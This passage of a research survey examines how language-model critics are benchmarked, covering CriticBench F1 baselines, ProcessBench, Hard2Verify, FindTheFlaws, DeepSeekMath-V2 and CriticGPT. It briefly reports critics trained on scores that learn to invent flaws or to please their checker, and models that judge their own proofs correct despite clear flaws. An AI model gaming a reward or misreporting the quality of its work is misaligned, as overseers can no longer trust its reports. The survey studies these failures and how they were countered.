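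Luo and colleagues concluded that their results support Eric Jang's earlier suggestion that critique is an emergent ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the usual definition, that an ability is emergent if models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it.

The evidence that critique emerges in this way is weak. Google had not published the parameter counts of the PaLM-2 models, and only the largest model scored clearly above chance. With only one such score, we can't distinguish a sudden improvement from the start of a gradual one.

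The choice of questions also lowered scores. When the researchers tested PaLM-2 without the filter for uncertain questions, its verdicts were more accurate on questions where it was more certain. With easier questions, the medium-sized models might have scored above chance too.

There is also a general argument that emergence can be an artifact of the metric. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made it about a range of reported abilities, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case. A model's underlying skill z grows smoothly with its size s, but the benchmark gives credit only when z exceeds a threshold τ:

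z = a log s + b

score = 1 if z > τ, and 0 otherwise

The score jumps from 0 to 1 at one size, even though the skill improves gradually. Averaging over many questions normally blurs this jump, because models pass the threshold on easy questions before hard ones. But Google's filter deliberately kept questions of similar difficulty, which would bring the thresholds closer together. However, the researchers averaged eight sampled runs per model, which softens the jump, so the metric is probably a smaller problem here than the selection of questions.

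Some reported jumps remain under a smoother metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams using the probability models gave to the right answer, and performance still began to rise sharply at a certain point in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that learned addition from different random starting points still fell into separate clusters on a continuous score. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on critique.

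The most relevant evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had 15 models check one another's answers and sorted the questions by difficulty. On medium questions, a model's accuracy as a critic rose linearly with its ability to solve problems. On hard questions it barely rose, and in math it leveled off at around 65%. On easy questions it rose steadily until the models could solve about 90% of problems themselves, and then steeply. The same models can therefore show linear improvement, a plateau or something like a jump, depending on which questions the benchmark includes. Google's results are compatible with critique improving gradually.

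### Seventeen models on fifteen datasets

Lin and colleagues built a broader benchmark from 15 datasets in five domains: math, code, commonsense questions, symbolic reasoning (such as working out dates) and algorithmic tasks (such as counting the objects in a list). Eight models wrote the 3,825 answers, and 17 models critiqued them.

They were also more careful about labels. In one multiple-choice problem, two machines make yo-yos at different speeds. A model calculated 120 minutes but chose option C, 36 minutes, which happened to be right. Automatic matching marked the answer as correct, GPT-4 flagged the reasoning, and a human reviewer labeled the answer as wrong.

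Each general-purpose model answered the questions itself (generation), gave verdicts on the fixed set of answers (critique), and tried to correct those answers (correction). Lin and colleagues scored generation and correction by accuracy and critique by F1.

They reported a roughly linear relation between generation and critique. Across the 15 general-purpose models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.80, or 0.67 without GPT-4, which was far ahead on both. Correction was less closely related. About 48% of the original answers were right, and only four of the 15 models raised that share when given worked examples. The others turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

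The main outlier was Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. It answered 45% of the questions correctly, more than the much larger Vicuna-33B, but its critique F1 was only 26, compared with Vicuna's 52. Lin and colleagues thought this might be due to its training data, which was largely textbook-like material and exercises. Such data may teach a model to solve problems without showing it many flawed solutions.

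Auto-J and UltraCM, two 13-billion-parameter models trained specifically to write critiques, scored 65.3 and 61.1. GPT-3.5 scored 51.4 when asked for an analysis and a verdict, and 59.9 with worked examples. The researchers took this as proof that critique training works.

### The critic that flags everything

These F1 scores need a baseline. Suppose that a share p of the answers are wrong, and that a critic flags a share q of all answers at random, without reading them. Its precision is p and its recall is q, so:

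F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

In this benchmark, 51.63% of the answers are wrong. A critic that flips a coin (q = 0.5) gets an F1 of 50.8, which is the baseline Lin and colleagues used. But a critic that flags every answer as wrong (q = 1) gets 68.1.

With worked examples, GPT-4 scored 86.0 and was the only model to beat 68.1. Neither of the two trained critics beat 68.1 either. GPT-3.5 outscored both critics, reaching 69.9 with a third prompt that asked for a verdict without an analysis. With the same prompt, the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B scored 67.6, almost exactly what it would have got by flagging everything. The F1 score alone is not enough to tell whether it flagged nearly everything.

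A model can have some skill as a critic and still fall short of this baseline. When Vicuna-13B gave verdicts without an analysis, it flagged 22% of the answers and had an F1 of 41. These figures imply that about 69% of the answers it flagged were wrong, well above the 52% expected from random flagging. Its accuracy was about 56%, compared with 52% for a critic that flags everything. When it wrote an analysis first, it flagged only 4.8% of the answers and its F1 fell to 12, but its precision was still about 70%, so the 29-point drop in F1 came almost entirely from flagging fewer answers.

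Phi-2's poor result may have a similar explanation. Its F1 of 26 means that it flagged at most 17% of the answers as wrong, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones. It may have been biased towards calling answers right, or bad at following the instructions, rather than unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The same problem affects another claim about size. Lin and colleagues wrote that models with more than 13 billion parameters have some critique ability because they scored better than a coin flip. Some smaller models may have failed to do so only because they rarely flagged anything, and one smaller model, Mistral-7B, did beat the coin flip, with a score of 55.7.

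The baselines also differ a lot between domains, because the share of wrong answers does.

| Domain | Answers that are wrong | F1, coin flip | F1, flag everything | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 66.5% | 57.1 | 79.9 | 62.0 | 92.6 |
| Code | 62.9% | 55.7 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 91.4 |
| Commonsense | 44.0% | 46.8 | 61.1 | 50.2 | 71.6 |
| Symbolic | 34.5% | 40.8 | 51.3 | 64.5 | 90.8 |
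| Algorithmic | 34.0% | 40.5 | 50.8 | 46.2 | 63.5 |

Relative to a baseline of flagging every answer, GPT-3.5 is better at critiquing symbolic reasoning than code. It scores 65 on symbolic reasoning, 13 points above the baseline, and 73 on code, which is below the baseline. GPT-4 beats the baseline in every domain, but by the least on commonsense questions, which is consistent with the idea that facts are harder to check than calculations.

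### Why critique F1 minus generation accuracy means little

Critique F1 and generation accuracy are different metrics, so subtracting a model's accuracy from its F1 may not give a meaningful generation-verification gap. Lin and colleagues came close to making this comparison when they plotted the two scores against each other and drew a line where they are equal. They concluded that models critique better than they generate in maths and code, but worse on algorithmic tasks.

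Judging answers by coin flip produces the same pattern. On math, the average model answered 35% of the questions correctly and a coin flip's F1 is 57, so critique appears to be 22 points ahead. On algorithmic tasks, the average model answered 65% correctly and a coin flip's F1 is about 40, so critique appears to be about 25 points behind. In a hard domain, models answer fewer questions correctly, and the benchmark also contains more wrong answers, which raises F1. In an easy domain, accuracy is higher and F1 is lower.

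Guessing also affects the two scores differently. A model that guesses the answer to an open math question will get close to 0%, whereas a critic can score anything from 0 to 68 without reading the answers. A score of 68 is higher than the generation accuracy of every model in the study except GPT-4, so the other 14 would all have appeared to critique better than they generate if they had flagged every answer.

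A gap is meaningful only if the scores being compared are on the same scale, as they were for the three gaps that Saunders and colleagues measured. Verifier gain also meets this condition because it is the difference between two accuracies on the same task.

There are also scores for critics that give no credit for flagging everything. Zhou and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the average of a critic's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, and is 50% for any critic that ignores what it reads. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

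MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of wrong answers that the critic flags, FN is the number of wrong answers it misses, FP is the number of right answers it flags, and TN is the number of right answers it does not flag. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect critic and about 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the errors.

The choice of metric matters. Llama-3-8B flagged 98.3% of the wrong solutions in that benchmark, but also 96.8% of the right ones, so it has an F1 of about 69 but a coefficient of only 0.05. GPT-4-Turbo scores about 84 and 0.63.

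Researchers still report plain F1. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trained a small critic to spot places where a model misquotes a table, and raised its F1 from 69.5 to 78.2. Half of the test items contained an error, so a critic that flagged every item would score 66.7. Training therefore increased the critic's margin over that baseline from 2.8 points to 11.5, a much larger relative improvement than the two F1 scores suggest.

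### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Neither benchmark checked whether the critic had found the actual error. Luo and colleagues justified this by citing evidence that models which reason correctly also tend to reach correct final answers. Lin and colleagues argued that human grading of critiques is expensive, and that grading by GPT-4 would be biased and make it impossible to test GPT-4 itself.

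Zeng and colleagues tested the assumption on about 3,000 solutions to GSM8K-style problems. Human annotators had marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution and explained the error. GPT-4-Turbo flagged 91.8% of the flawed solutions but correctly explained the error in only 46.3%, about half of those it flagged. Llama-3-8B flagged more of the flawed solutions than GPT-4-Turbo but correctly explained the error in only 15%.

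The problem is smaller in recent models. Mahmud audited 1,309 cases in which a model correctly called a hardware design buggy, and in 94% of them the model also named the real defect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which rejected more than half of the correct designs, each had eight or nine correct bug verdicts that did not count because their technical claims were false.

A model's verdict can also contradict its own explanation. In 15 of the responses that Mahmud collected, a model gave its verdict first, worked through the logic, and reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, called a circuit correct and then explained why it was buggy. Verdict-only scoring counts these responses as plain errors. When the models had to reason before giving a verdict, all 15 verdicts were correct, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%.

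One remedy is to credit a verdict only when the judge gives the right reason for it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) does this in a test where some answers cite a document that a newer version has replaced. The judge gets credit only if it names that document and gives its replacement as the reason. A judge that reports a "content error" gets no credit, even though it has detected a problem.

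Labels based on final answers are another source of error. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic examined 195 solutions with the right final answer and rejected the reasoning in 181. A benchmark that labels by final answer would count all 181 as false alarms. The critic may have been too harsh, since it also rejected all 195 solutions with wrong answers. A person reviewed only eight of the 181 rejections, and agreed with all eight. Still, some solutions marked correct in Google's math set probably had faulty reasoning too, and critics that objected to them would have lost points.

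### What newer models add

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of either benchmark's critique test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest thing is Wizwand's leaderboard *Correction on CriticBench (test)*, which has results from May 2026 for the correction task in four of Lin and colleagues' domains. Qwen3-32B averages 75.9 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B averages 68.8, compared with 73.4 for GPT-4's original scores in the same domains. These scores are little evidence of critique ability, because the test conditions may differ and a model can score well on correction by solving the problem from scratch.

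Verdicts on code have improved since PaLM-2-L's 54%. On Mahmud's hardware designs, half of which were buggy, Claude Haiku 5.5 was right 97.4% of the time without running anything. The designs are not comparable in difficulty to Google's Python programs, which were selected to be confusing, but chance is 50% in both tests. Larger models were not always more accurate among the 12 tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a larger class than Haiku, scored 93.0% and rejected 11% of the correct designs, compared with Haiku's 2%.

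Recent critics err in different directions, which a single score does not show. The hardware reviewers rejected correct designs 5.5 times as often as they missed bugs. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges of answers to math and general reasoning questions, 60–65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

The errors that critics need to find are also changing. Both CriticBench studies found that critics did better on answers by weaker models. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The weaker model often contradicted itself or made other obvious errors. The stronger one tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

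## Locating the wrong step in a worked solution: ProcessBench and FindTheFlaws

A critic's verdict can be right for the wrong reason. If the critic also has to name the first wrong step, it gets credit only for pointing to the right place, and lucky guesses become much rarer. Suppose that a critic flags a share q of solutions without reading them, and picks one of the k steps at random in each. It is then right about 1 − q of the sound solutions and q/k of the flawed ones. Zheng and colleagues score ProcessBench by the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, which for such a critic is at most:

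best blind F1 = 2 / (1 + √k)²

If the critic only has to say whether a solution contains an error, k is 1 and the maximum is 50%. If it has to locate the error in a nine-step solution, k is 9 and the maximum is 12.5%. Errors aren't spread evenly over the steps, so a critic that favors the most likely positions can do somewhat better. A critic that flags every solution, or none, scores zero.

The critic may still name the right step but misdescribe the error, and only a test that grades the explanation will detect this.

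### The construction of ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to math problems, 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from the harder MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, so the flaws are natural. Some models broke their work into many tiny steps and others into a few long paragraphs, so another model re-divided the text into steps of similar size.

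One problem is to find the angle n between 0° and 180° whose cosine equals that of 568°. Qwen2-7B correctly reduced 568° to 208°, but then used the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, and got 28° instead of 152°. A critic has to identify the step that uses this identity. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, did so by testing the identity at 30° and finding that the two sides differed.

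Only the earliest error counts because later steps are hard to classify. If a solution gets x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid for the wrong x.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they hesitated on competition problems they weren't sure how to solve. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions, which the models under test did not get. Three annotators had to agree on a location. If the first three disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then, if needed, a fifth, and they discarded the solution if no three agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, and the remaining ones are probably easier to judge than typical solutions to these problems.

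The labels also show that, among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained an error in their reasoning on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

### General models and trained step scorers

Zheng and colleagues tested general models and process reward models, which are trained to score each step. They asked the general models for the first wrong step. For the process reward models, they took the first step that scored below a threshold as the model's answer.

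| Model | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Step scorer, automatic labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Step scorer | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Step scorer, human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | General | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
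| o1-mini | Reasoning | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The automatic labels are a likely reason for Math-Shepherd's low score. Its developers estimated how good a step is by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer. On hard problems, models often reach the right answer through bad steps, which makes these labels unreliable. The scorer that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels held up better on Omni-MATH. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a scorer trained on a large number of step-level labels did best on ProcessBench, while one trained on labels inferred without step annotation did very poorly.

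Larger models generally scored higher. Llama-3.1 rose from 5.1 at 8 billion parameters to 52.7 at 70 billion, and Qwen2.5 from 32.6 at 7 billion to 61.2 at 72 billion, although its 14-billion version (52.2) beat its 32-billion one (49.3). The weak models failed in opposite ways. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 2.7% of the correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 96.8% of them but located the error in only 14.8% of the flawed ones.

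### Harder proofs

ProcessBench consists mostly of problems with a single final answer, and its solutions come from models that are now weak. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and human experts spent more than 500 hours labeling all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an unjustified claim or followed from an earlier mistake. By this standard, only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

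Scores for finding the first error were much lower here than on ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scores each step of a solution, fell from 78.3 to 37.3. The best of the 29 critics, GPT-5, scored 69.7.

The weaker critics approved nearly every step. GPT-4.1's scores imply that, when it labeled every step, it approved about 98% of the sound ones and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. In another case, a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro included a step stating that an equation held for all inputs, but the proof covered only one. The human annotators objected to the step, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the generalization.

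The step scorers' 37.3 is well above chance for finding the first error. These solutions have about nine steps each, so a critic that picks steps at random would score at most about 12. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the step scorers did worse than chance because they treat 50 as the score of a random guesser, but 50 is the baseline for judging only whether a solution is correct.

They also found that the three models labeled their own steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps, and took this as evidence that checking is easier than solving. This is a weak test for most problems. A model that approves every step will agree with the experts on exactly the share of steps it got right, so it only has to do slightly better than that to pass. If it got 20% of the steps right, it could pass by labeling them with coin flips, which would give 50% agreement on average.

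### How much reasoning training helped

Models trained to reason at length before answering are much better at finding errors. The comparisons below use the score for locating the first error.

| Test | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, majority of eight answers | Qwen2.5-32B: 49.3 | QwQ-32B-Preview: 71.5 | 22 |
| ProcessBench, one answer | Qwen2.5-32B: 45.2 | QwQ-32B-Preview: 49.1 | 4 |
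| ProcessBench, one answer | GPT-4o: 61.9 | o1-mini: 87.9 | 26 |
| Hard2Verify | Qwen2.5-14B: 18.9 | Qwen3-14B: 37.3 | 18 |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-4.1: 21.3 | o3: 57.3 | 36 |

None of these pairs perfectly isolates the effect of training, because the models also differ in age, data or size. The 4-point difference comes from greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next word. Greedy decoding may work poorly for reasoning models, but the result also means that QwQ's lead over GPT-4o on ProcessBench depended on giving QwQ eight attempts and GPT-4o only one.

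Varying how long one model reasons gives a cleaner comparison. Pandit and colleagues had models label every step at low and high reasoning effort. With high effort, the F1 score of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 to 74.6, that of gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9, and GPT-5's rose by about nine points. By contrast, taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort attempts by gpt-oss-20B barely changed its F1 score.

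Size mattered less among the reasoning models. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 scored 34.3 on finding the first error at 8 billion parameters, 37.3 at 14 billion, 26.8 at 32 billion and 50.8 at 235 billion. Another Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 50.5. Kimi K2, the best general model without reasoning training, scored 31.4. All the Qwen3 models except the 32-billion one beat it, though it is far larger than most of them.

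Some of this improvement probably reflects better problem-solving, since critics often solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one given. Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking of critics roughly follows their ability to solve very hard problems.

### Explaining errors in other expert fields

Testing whether the skill carries over beyond mathematics requires expert-labeled errors from other domains. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects such errors in medicine, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on formal logic, as well as in mathematics. Models made the medical errors on questions chosen because they were hard for models, while experts wrote the flawed solutions to the graduate-level science questions. In the law, Lojban and surgery sets, experts judged model-written answers sentence by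 sentence.

Each critic gave a verdict and described any error it found. Another model, a version of Claude, then judged whether the description matched the expert's. This tests more than whether a critic can locate the wrong step, because a critic that picks the right step for the wrong reason should fail.

| Field | Best verdict F1 | F1 for approving everything | Flaws correctly identified, best model | Flaws correctly identified, human experts |
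|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 93.7 | 43.7 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 79.9 | 66.7 | 69.1% | – |
| Theorem-based problems | 87.2 | 66.7 | 87.4% | – |
| Arguments about code | 97.0 | 50.8 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Law | 90.1 | 67.1 | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Lojban | 90.3 | 55.2 | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Surgery | 93.6 | 81.4 | 81.9% | 84.6% |

The F1 scores here use sound work as the positive class, so a critic that approves everything gets a substantial score. The best scores on medicine and surgery are almost identical, but they beat the approve-everything critic by 50 points in medicine and only 12 in surgery, where most sentences were sound.

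The best model varied by domain. OpenAI's o3 led in medicine, science and code, and was the only model to match the human experts on Lojban. The Claude models did well at identifying errors in law, where o3-mini and GPT-4o did very poorly. o3-mini was strong in science, however. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the error.

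This suggests that a critic's ranking in one field does not reliably predict its ranking in another, at least for models below the top. But the law set contains only 40 answers, and its error bars are very large. The fields also differ in how the errors arose and in how much text the critic had to judge, so the low score on science may reflect subtle expert-written flaws more than the subject. A Claude model did the grading and may have favored some styles of explanation.

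The human baselines also differ. In medicine, the baseline is a single clinician, whom nearly all the models beat. In surgery, it is a majority vote of three clinicians, which no model clearly beat. The science questions had no human baseline, so the researchers gave o3 both the sound and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. It matched the expert 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best model without this help. This suggests that critics missed some errors they could recognize once they knew the sound solution.

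The programming set also tests how well models judge critiques. A model reads a program and an argument that the program is right or wrong, then decides whether the argument is sound. The best model identified the flaw in 76.8% of the bad arguments. Recchia and colleagues then selected 294 arguments that gave the right verdict on the program for the wrong reason. On these, the best model identified the flaw in 40.1% and the human experts in 26.4%. Flaws are apparently harder to identify when an argument reaches the right conclusion. The experts' low score also suggests that they often disagreed about what the flaw was, which would limit how high any judge could score.

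Recchia and colleagues suggest using these differences to test methods of supervising models. Llama 3.3 70B, often the weakest, could be the judge, and a model of middling ability could be the system it supervises. Expert labels or a stronger model such as o3 would then show whether critiques had led the judge to the real flaws. All of these models are old by late 2026, but the design only requires models that differ in ability.

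### Checking that the reported flaws are real

Training on verdicts or scores can teach a critic to invent flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic of mathematical proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. It listed the problems with a proof and gave a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and training rewarded it for getting close to the score s from human experts:

score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

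Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0.5 because it leaves out a case. A critic that gives it 0.5 but cites an arithmetic slip that isn't there gets the full reward.

To prevent this, experts also graded some of the critiques themselves, and the team trained a second checker on these grades. It reads the proof and the critique, and judges whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The first critic's reward then became a product:

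reward = format reward × score reward × critique quality

A critique that reports the imaginary slip now earns no reward if the second checker rates its quality zero. After this training, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Testing only the accuracy of those scores would have missed the improvement. But the second checker also measured the improvement, so some of it may come from the critic learning what this checker accepts.

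Confirming a reported flaw does little to reveal flaws the critic missed, so Shao and colleagues generated many critiques of each proof. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score passed checking, the proof got that score. If no critique found a valid flaw, the proof got full marks. Unclear cases went to human experts or were dropped. This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

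The team also found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the model for both good proofs (weight 0.76) and honest self-critique (weight 0.24). The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it could usually identify the real flaws in its own proof.

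*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best inexpensive open-weight judges agreed with human pass-or-fail grades as well as frontier models did, at 1–10% of the cost. It is less certain that judges and humans agree on why a proof fails. *GTBench* (2026) compared a model judge with three experts on graduate-level graph theory proofs, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.48–0.64 between the judge and each expert, and 0.48–0.77 between experts. On one topic, the experts attributed most failures to made-up statements, while the judge attributed failures in the same answers to use of the wrong algorithm.

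### Finding an error and repairing it

In 2023, finding errors seemed to be the main obstacle to self-correction. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 solutions by PaLM 2 to simple tasks such as sorting words or doing arithmetic. In one, the model dropped "hypochlorite" while sorting four words. Non-experts agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake, or recognized that there was none, only 52.9% of the time.

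More careful checking did not reliably help. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step separately, it reached 91% on tracking shuffled objects but only 10% on logical deduction. One problem was that each extra check could raise a false alarm, which lowered accuracy on solutions without errors.

Models given the location of the first mistake could correct it, and their accuracy rose on all five tasks. But the location also shows which solutions contain a mistake, so models can leave the others alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from not changing right answers to wrong ones.

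The inability to find errors now looks like a limitation of earlier models. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) still reported failures on students' solutions, even when models could see a reference solution, but o1-mini had already located most of the errors in ProcessBench. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), errors were instead harder to repair than to locate. GPT-6 Astra looked for errors in Qwen3.8-27B's answers to graduate-level science questions and proposed a minimal repair for each error. Another OpenAI model confirmed 11 of 12 error locations but only 6 of the 11 corresponding repairs. The sample is tiny and doesn't include errors that GPT-6 Astra missed.

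Finding the wrong step remains difficult in long tasks. An AI agent can take many steps to fix software, for example, and an early mistake may not cause visible trouble until much later. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) had models label every step in such runs. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none was best in every domain. On software engineering, the two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, identified the exact step only 17.9% and 19.1% of the time. Within each domain, the longest runs were the hardest.

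Training a model specifically to locate errors helps, but the skill carries over better to new benchmarks than to new agent frameworks, the software that organizes an agent's work. *RecordRoute* (2026) trained a locator on records of agents' work from 15 benchmarks and tested it on a sixteenth, repeating this for each benchmark. The locator named the exact step 82% of the time. On runs from frameworks it had not seen in training, its accuracy averaged 55% across frameworks. When all of these runs were pooled, its accuracy was 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always guessing the last step.

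## Bugs planted in code: CriticGPT and later tests

Experts had to find the errors in each ProcessBench solution before critics could be scored on it. McAleese and colleagues avoided this search by paying people to insert errors into code. They used the altered code to train and test CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest, but later tests of code review have had the same difficulties.

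CriticGPT reads a request and the code that ChatGPT wrote in response, then quotes the parts it flags as problems and comments on each. One request was for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT identified this as insecure because a folder with a similar name, such as /safedir2, would also pass the check. But it also flagged the code for opening files only for reading, which it claimed could create vulnerabilities. A single score for the whole critique would hide the difference between the valuable first comment and the distracting second one.

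### Planting a bug and rating the critiques

The planting procedure had four steps:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description.

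The third step made the bugs noticeably subtler, though the team did not strictly enforce it. Contractors tested many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early CriticGPT. This may skew comparisons between the two, since choosing bugs that a critic sometimes misses lowers that critic's score.

Raters used a scale from 1 to 7 to judge separately whether each critique pointed out the known bug, whether it covered all the clear and severe problems (which the team called comprehensiveness), and whether it contained a trivial or invented complaint. They also rated how concise it was and how good it was overall compared with the others. When the team tested finished critics, raters did not know who or what had written each critique, and nobody rated their own.

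Raters agreed most about whether a critique had caught the known bug, because they had a description of the bug and only had to check whether the critique made the same point. A rater judging comprehensiveness has to search the program for anything the critique missed, and two raters may find different things. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code was an ordinary poor answer by ChatGPT, but they agreed significantly more when the code contained a planted bug with a description.

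Agreement among raters matters for training as well as testing, because CriticGPT learned to write critiques that would score highly with a reward model that predicts human ratings. If raters disagree, the reward model has less to learn from. The team also trained critics without planted bugs, and GPT-4 rated these much worse on both natural and planted bugs.

### Contractors and larger models as yardsticks

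The human critics came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. They could run the code and consult manuals, but both CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons.

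McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models. They attributed the contractors' poor results mainly to their making fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the relevant Python libraries, and some bugs were hard to find.

Other contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. Raters preferred the result to an unaided contractor's critique 60% of the time, a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference. In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI described people with help as outperforming those without it 60% of the time, but the figure measures which critique raters preferred, not how accurately the contractors judged the code.

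The team trained critics of several sizes to see how much the special training helped. They measured size by pre-training compute, the amount of calculation a model uses while learning to predict text. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs. The team extended the trend for ChatGPT and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT. They called this extrapolation naive. It also applies only to planted bugs, which made up most of CriticGPT's training data, so the training probably helped less with natural ones.

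### How longer critiques trade precision for recall

Because longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more spurious complaints, the team developed a search procedure, force sampling beam search, to control the tradeoff:

1. The procedure starts the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so the model has to pick a piece of code and comment on it. The model writes four versions.
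2. The reward model scores the versions, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The procedure opens a new quotation at the end of each, and the model writes four continuations of both. This step and the previous one repeat until there have been four rounds of writing, which produce 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques.
4. From all 28, the procedure picks the critique with the highest total score.

total score = reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

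Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique with two comments and 0.4 to one with five. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique scores higher. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. Developers can therefore adjust the balance between recall and precision by changing the bonus, without retraining the model. The team tried four settings, which produced averages of two, three, four and five comments per critique. The standard CriticGPT used the setting that averaged four.

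Trivial and invented complaints were still much more common in the models' critiques than in people's. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer spurious complaints, a better balance than the models could produce at any setting. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own.

OpenAI later gave up some recall for precision in a code reviewer that it released to customers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wrote that CriticGPT had not been suitable for practical use. The new reviewer could read the whole codebase and run code, and the team trained it to raise few false alarms because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted comments that maximize:

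P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth making if this is above zero, which happens when:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If missing the bug would waste an hour later, the reviewer should report it when more than 15/70, or 21%, sure that it is real. If missing it would waste only 6 minutes, the threshold rises to 15/16, or 94%. So the right balance depends on how serious the suspected bug is.

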